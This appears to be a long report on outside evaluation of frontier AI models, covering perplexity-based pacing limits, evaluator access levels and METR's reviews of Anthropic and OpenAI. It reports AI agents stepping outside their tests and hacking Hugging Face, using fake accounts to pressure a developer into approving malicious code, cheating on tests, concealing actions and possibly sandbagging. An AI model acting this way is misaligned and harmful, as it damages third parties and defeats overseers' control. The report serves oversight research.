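2. **The probability of every token in a text the checker supplies.** Samples are a poor substitute. If the next token has a chance of one in a thousand, it takes many thousands of samples to estimate that one probability well, and a text has thousands of tokens.
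3. **Text that was not in the training data.** If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 had memorized a tenth of the text and predicted it perfectly, its score would fall to 0.72. That is as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.
4. **A common unit.** Companies divide text into tokens differently.

OpenAI measured its models on text held back from its own codebase, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this unlikely but possible. A neutral body could instead use text written after the models finished training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a third party could build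 a shared dataset fairly easily.

The choice of unit strongly affects measured perplexity. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.75. On Pachocki's scale, that is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes most of the problem.

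A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could more subtly flatten the model's probabilities, so that it ranked the same tokens first but gave them less weight. An evaluator who saw all the probabilities could reverse this. To catch other tricks, Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training data and algorithms, and perhaps fine-tune the model to recover abilities the company had hidden. AL2 access might therefore be enough to measure perplexity, but enforcing a limit on it would take something closer to AL3.

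### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not measure reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. A limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while the limit was in force and use them once it was lifted, a problem that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also takes from Anthropic's reply.

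OpenAI's models support the first objection. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica puts their capability scores at 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

Because some models are free to download, an outsider could estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it is, especially because companies under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

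These objections apply to using perplexity as the only limit. They are weaker against letting outsiders check perplexity, because a measure can miss much of what matters and still show whether a company's pretraining has sped up. Larsen and colleagues see most of the same problems but still favor a limit if a reasonable third party oversees it.

### Who gets access

OpenAI and Anthropic have run programs that give approved researchers free credits to use their commercial models. Applicants describe a project and the company decides whether to support it. The credits help with the cost of replication, but researchers usually get the same model and safeguards as paying customers. This falls short of the access level that Charnock and colleagues call AL1. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 gives trusted partners a more capable system, but mainly for them to use rather than to verify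 claims about its capabilities.

Companies mostly choose evaluators for deeper access one at a time, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was OpenAI or Anthropic in every case. The other three had no company involvement and tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let people download their models. An evaluator can therefore study models from a company that cooperates or that releases them for download, but has few options when a company does neither.

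The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is meant to make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days, about four times as long as the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. After a release, signatories must also give outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought, and publish their criteria for judging applications.

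The Code does not define "appropriate" for each kind of test. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their interpretation, and they accept that others may disagree. Under it, a signatory would have to provide at least AL1, and a week with an ordinary account would not be enough.

Published criteria would help, but many academics would still find it hard to qualify. A company preparing a release wants evaluators who are free in a particular month, have secure computers and can keep results confidential. A doctoral student who needs to publish may not be able to accept those terms. Researchers who study long-term questions, such as how a model affects its users over a year, need access that continues after the company replaces the model. Charnock and colleagues say replication also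 depends on such stable access.

Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal is much larger and would give ten thousand researchers access. The argument for including so many is that different people look for different things. If each researcher had a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a group of 50 would have about a 5% chance of finding it, and a group of ten thousand would almost certainly find it. Adding people also raises the risk of leaks. If each person had a one in ten thousand chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.5% with 50 people and 63% with ten thousand.

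The harm a leak could do depends on the level of access. Someone with AL1 (black-box) access can reveal what the model did and how to get past its safeguards, but cannot leak the model itself. It therefore seems reasonable to give many people black-box access and only a few access to the internals.

### Security risks and safeguards

Access to a model's internals can reveal more than the company intends. A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 200,000 tokens. If the list has 10,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore work out the list's length, which companies usually keep secret because it indicates the model's size. Giving evaluators only the probabilities they need makes this harder.

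Charnock and colleagues also worry about misuse and accidental leaks. A model version without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and criminals could use a list of ways past the filters. An evaluator who works with several companies may accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

The tests can be dangerous even if every evaluator is honest, because the conditions needed to test a model's capabilities fairly also allow it to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and no cyber safeguards, the model took actions outside the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

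AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most of its evaluations by October 1. By then it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. A university laboratory running similar tests would need similar protections, which AISI built with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

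Other industries already have many safeguards for confidential information. Companies can keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators work through an interface that records what they do. Accounts can expire automatically and show each person only what the job requires. The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room at the company. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarize material too sensitive to show an auditor directly; the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

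Sometimes the evaluator has secrets too, such as test questions that the company must not see in case it trains on them. A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and release only certain results, such as a score.
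2. The chip loads the program and signs a hash of it, so both sides can confirm that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The company sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score. The evaluator never sees the model, and the company never sees the questions.

The same method could calculate perplexity on a secret text. But Charnock and colleagues say that these tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models, and existing enclaves require everyone to be online at once. An enclave can show only which file it tested. To confirm that this file is the model the company actually uses, the evaluator would have to inspect the company's systems, or the company would have to run them in enclaves too.

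## What reviewers with confidential evidence have found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, each based partly on confidential evidence. METR agreed every time that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But it became more critical of Anthropic's arguments, and in the last review it thought Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold that the company had publicly said it was below.

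### The checklist answer that changed

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or a similar model would act against its developers' intentions in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. One of their main arguments was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.

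METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below its threshold for autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions in writing. They included the following:

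- Nobody had trained the model to quietly do worse at relevant tasks.
- The model did not do unusually large amounts of hidden calculation between the words it wrote.
- Nobody had trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless.
- Nobody had seen the model hold back in tests, at any stage of training.
- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen.

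METR had used a similar checklist a few months earlier, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A checklist makes it harder for a company to mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, because the company would have to write something false. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

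Anthropic changed one of its answers after METR asked for details. The company had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. A developer creates such pressure if, for example, it penalizes a model for writing about cheating, which may teach the model to cheat without writing about it. When Anthropic looked again, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and discussed the issue publicly in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

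This correction weakened one of Anthropic's arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model under such pressure might conceal bad intentions without having to plan the concealment in writing. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but had managed only one interview when it published. If one in ten of the relevant employees would reveal a false answer, interviewing one at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it, while interviewing 15 would have a 79% chance. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much effective computing power had increased between models. That estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet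 3.7 to Opus 4.

METR thought Opus 4 might be able to do many hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that ran the model 1,000 times and took a vote. If the right answer came up in 30% of runs and the most common wrong answer in 20%, the right one would lead by about 100 votes, with a standard error of about 22, so it would almost always win. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, because such scaffolds were impractical and the ability to do hour-long tasks reliably was probably still far below what sabotage would require.

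METR's comments improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. But METR published only the totals for the earlier version, so readers could not see which problems Anthropic had fixed.

### A sound conclusion from a survey of 16 people

METR was more open about such changes in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report's February 11 and March 3 versions and explained how the reviews differed. It had read an unredacted copy and other private material, and it also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not released. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but criticized parts of the analysis.

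The next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

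The missing answer made little difference on its own. If all 16 employees had said no, and they were a random sample of the staff, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes would be 17%, compared with 18% for 15 employees. The small sample matters much more, because even a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about one in six staff disagreeing.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work, and this could be dangerous too. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

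On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. An outsider could have cited the lack of public reports without any confidential access. METR published this review in two versions as well, one on the report as it had received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections.

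### Low risk because the models were not capable enough

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. They had less evidence than METR had a year earlier, because they saw only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

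The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They made small changes to the review in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

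If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do serious harm, the argument for their safety stops holding as they improve. How long it holds depends on how fast Anthropic is improving them, which another METR team was studying at the time.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in pace?

That team wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. Anthropic gave the team data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used in each area of training. The team also saw benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work,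 and forecasts for a future model.

Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's estimate therefore relies heavily on scores that Anthropic measured.

The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. If the index had gained 15 points a year before and 28.5 points a year after, for example, the acceleration would be 28.5 / 15, or 1.9 times. The results depended on how METR did the analysis:

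| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case adding their models could hide a real acceleration at Anthropic.

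METR's conclusion is also narrower than press coverage suggested. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks and was uncertain how well these reflect broader abilities. Anthropic's best models also get close to full marks on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

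METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

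### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Doubling the overall pace requires AI to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

In her model, a company's progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Let *s* be the pace at which methods used to improve and *c* the pace at which training compute grew. If compute keeps growing at the same rate while total progress doubles, methods must improve *k* times as fast as before:

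2(s + c) = ks + c, so k = 2 + c/s

If compute previously contributed between half as much as methods and the same amount, *k* is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra used a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so labor has to speed up by the square of *k*, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also run out sooner when a company finds them faster, so keeping up the pace takes ever more labor. She guessed that the speed-up now required was about tenfold and stressed that this was very uncertain.

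Cotra's assumptions are close to Greenblatt's. If *c* is half of *s*, her model is the same as his formula with *a* set to 0.5, and both give a required productivity gain of about 6.3 times before allowing for ideas running out. Anthropic had said in the spring that it would need a 40-fold gain to double its progress, far more than either model requires. Anthropic employees later reported informally that internal models sped them up about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, because METR has repeatedly found such self-reports unreliable.

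### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were also redacted. Seeing this evidence might not settle the question because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it.

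METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

### The August report, in public and in private

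On the same day as its assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might have crossed its early warning line by then.

Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR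 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR later gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale around 1.9, that implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Readers of the public version could not tell that Anthropic itself considered a figure above two plausible.

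### From "not yet" to "met"

Within three months of the August report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which Cotra says has two conditions in the company's safety policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

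The events came in this order:

- **July 2026:** The version of the policy with these conditions took effect.
- **August 12:** METR began its assessment.
- **August 14:** Anthropic published the risk report, which put the speed-up at less than two.
- **October 29:** METR finished its work at Anthropic.
- **Early November:** A few days before METR published, Anthropic stated in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
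- **November 5:** METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. The next day, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.
- **November 9:** Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the company did not think this model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.
- **November 10:** Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold.

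Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card and the prospectus can both be true. The system card is about one model, and the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The order of events does not show whether METR's work changed Anthropic's mind. Before METR published anything, the company warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But it must already have known what METR had found, since it had to read the assessment to redact it. Anthropic was also collecting its own new data throughout. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

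The final statement is even harder for outsiders to check than the August one because it depends on Anthropic's forecasts for models that did not yet exist. METR saw some of these forecasts but could not publish the details.

### Four companies at the same time

Reviews of Anthropic's reports cannot show whether other developers are in a similar position. METR therefore tried a broader procedure in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission. The procedure went as follows:

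1. METR set an assessment window from February 16 to March 16.
2. Each company let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. It also filled in a questionnaire and shared other private evidence.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, based on its tests and analysis.
4. Each company decided which of its private evidence METR could make public.
5. METR published a joint report in May, with a statement about what was missing.

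*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement, explains that METR grouped its six main findings under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers capability, or what harmful actions the agents could take if they tried. Motive covers why they might try, and opportunity covers whether they would get the chance.

The fixed window freed METR from the launch deadline that comes with pre-release evaluations, and let it look at all four companies over the same period. But the findings were about two months old when the report came out. At the rate METR later measured, time horizons grow by about half in that time.

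METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In November it had to say nearly the opposite about Anthropic. The subjects were different, and a rival could learn more from a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research than from an account of what its agents might do wrong. Neither statement covers information that a company chose not to show METR.

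### Advice on methods, and tests before release

Reviewers can also help a company design its tests. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 summary of METR's recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss, and of what OpenAI did in response. People can download the gpt-oss models, so other researchers can check OpenAI's results on the same models. But OpenAI also cannot withdraw the models or stop anyone from training them further, so the design of the experiments mattered more than usual.

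When METR evaluates a model before release, it can find problems that the scores do not show. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. It reports that this review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Both findings affected how much METR could trust the scores.

More capable models have made such evaluations harder. The Decoder reports that METR placed Claude Mythos Preview "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks." METR's example tasks include training a simple classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a hard-to-fool image model, which takes about four hours. METR responded to this limit by building harder tasks.

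Until such tasks are ready, an evaluator has to rely more on what the company tells it, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What readers have to take on trust

The public could have noticed from the scores of released models that Anthropic was speeding up, but could not have taken its internal models into account or known that Anthropic had privately called a doubling plausible. The public also could not have corrected the company's first answer about its training of Opus 4, because Anthropic gave METR that answer in confidence.

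Readers of the November assessment still cannot check why METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this on trust because Anthropic redacted the details.

METR's judgment is worth taking seriously because it took no payment for the work and has openly criticized Anthropic's reports. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm an existing belief. But they worked from data that Anthropic had collected, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

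Readers cannot infer from Anthropic's interests whether any error would make the figure too high or too low. In August, a lower figure kept the company below its own warning line. By November, it was preparing to sell shares, and investors may welcome faster progress.

Outsiders will be able to test part of the estimate later. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old pace, its 2027 models should score well above the old trend on tests that other people run. Outsiders will not be able to tell from those scores how much of the improvement came from AI.

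## Who controls an outside review: contracts, redactions and funding

Most confidential reviews happen only if the company agrees to them, and the company can then influence what the reviewer finds. It can choose the reviewer and the questions, limit the reviewer's time and access to models, remove material from the published text, and decide whether to invite the reviewer back.

Companies have good reason for some of this control, because reviewers may leak trade secrets or have them stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. But a company can use the same terms to withhold embarrassing results, and readers of the published review often cannot tell why something is missing.

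A company's control over an outside review starts when it chooses the reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to them. A company can limit a review even if it picks a demanding reviewer, because every reviewer has a specialty. METR studies the behavior of AI agents, for example, so a company that hires only METR after a security breach may learn little about how well its network was protected.

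### Questions that needed a reason in advance

Ajeya Cotra ran the process behind METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July 2026, she described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how the companies' terms had limited the work.

METR had to decide what argument to make about risk before it saw the evidence, then write questions to fit. Each question had to have an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in something other than English, because it already had that specific worry. All four companies said their models did not. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

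Narrow questions mostly reveal problems the reviewer has already imagined. Anthropic corrected its answer about how it had trained Opus 4 because METR had known to ask about that kind of training. If there was another flaw nobody at METR had thought of, the checklist would probably not have revealed it.

METR's contacts at the companies passed the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received an official response. Lawyers try to make answers defensible, so this process is probably better at preventing false statements than at bringing out useful details that nobody asked for.

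Only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence for months, until the companies finished their redactions. Once the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many points the group had not considered. In METR's first exercise inside a company, the group was a single employee, who spent three weeks trying not to reveal anything in meetings with his manager.

Cotra would prefer to let outsiders see almost everything that a company's own researchers see, except the models' weights (the numbers in a trained model), customer data and a few other secrets. She accepts that the companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside audits is more likely, and wants more reviewers to work inside the companies.

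### The terms of the Hugging Face review

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They describe the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26.

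OpenAI limited the review to events from June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. But the terms did not allow the reviewers to check whether the June 26 access was the first. They also excluded two things OpenAI had described publicly: related behavior during training, which went back to May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

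The agreement allowed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behavior?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was reasonable. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question also suited OpenAI, because it drew attention to the test's faults.

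The reviewers could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. They also could not assess the extent of the security damage or OpenAI's safeguards, investigation, and planned fixes.

The reviewers also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way to find the cause of the behavior, which is to rerun the task with one thing changed and see whether the model acts differently. The reviewers could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%.

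### Two return visits

The review was originally planned as a two-day visit. During that visit and the next, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers could learn a lot about the attack from these transcripts, but not what share of all the agents had joined it, because the search favored agents that had.

In drafts of their report, the reviewers pointed out the limits of the data, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and again on August 15. For the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the total came to about 1,300.

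The reviewers then checked whether the set was complete. They took 100 random messages from a separate record of the board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A company that left out some transcripts would probably fail this check, unless it also removed the matching messages from the other record.

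OpenAI had a reason to cooperate. If it had refused, the reviewers would have said in their published report that they had seen only a selected part of the evidence. A reviewer who can publish the limits of a review therefore has some leverage even without a right to more data.

### Redaction and editing

OpenAI agreed from the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in public. The reviewers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

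METR's public reports of this kind open with a statement about redactions. In this one, METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers cannot check this, but METR would have to lie to hide an important cut, which is much riskier than saying nothing.

Redacting facts from a review is different from editing its argument. According to Backlist, the companies in the Frontier Risk Report could withhold evidence but had no editorial control. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions. The reviewers did not have to accept it, but in response they made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A request to soften a sentence is harder to refuse when it comes from a company that can also redact facts and decide whether to invite the reviewers back.

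The reviewers wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims, so readers can reasonably trust the stated facts more than the tone.

### What METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

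An investigation would first establish what happened and what the agents were trying to do. It would then look for the cause, for example by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, and whether the company's planned fixes would address it. The proposal asked for much more access than METR and Redwood got at OpenAI:

| METR's proposal | The review at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
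| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most missing a little |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Training was out of scope |
| Ideally, retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

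METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The review at OpenAI fits that description fairly well. The narrow scope would become a problem if companies treated the first investigation as the only one.

Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation in September 2026. The investigators would need access to the models and training data to explain why an incident happened, which is access that the reviewers at OpenAI did not have.

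### Was the Hugging Face review independent?

Critics argued that the review was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the reviewers, the dates and the questions, and could cut the text. The three reviewers had six days to study an incident involving more than a thousand agents. If OpenAI disliked the result, it could refuse them access next time. The critics thought OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one, and some wanted laws requiring such investigations after serious incidents.

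They also objected to how the reviewers had analyzed the transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model in a lie, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

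The case for the review is that without it, the public would have depended on OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign of redaction in them. They published findings unflattering to the company. The critics could describe the review's limits in such detail because OpenAI had let METR publish them.

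Hugging Face did not need permission to study its own systems. It reported that it had cut off the agents' access on July 13, and METR's transcripts supported this. So a company that OpenAI did not control supported at least one important fact.

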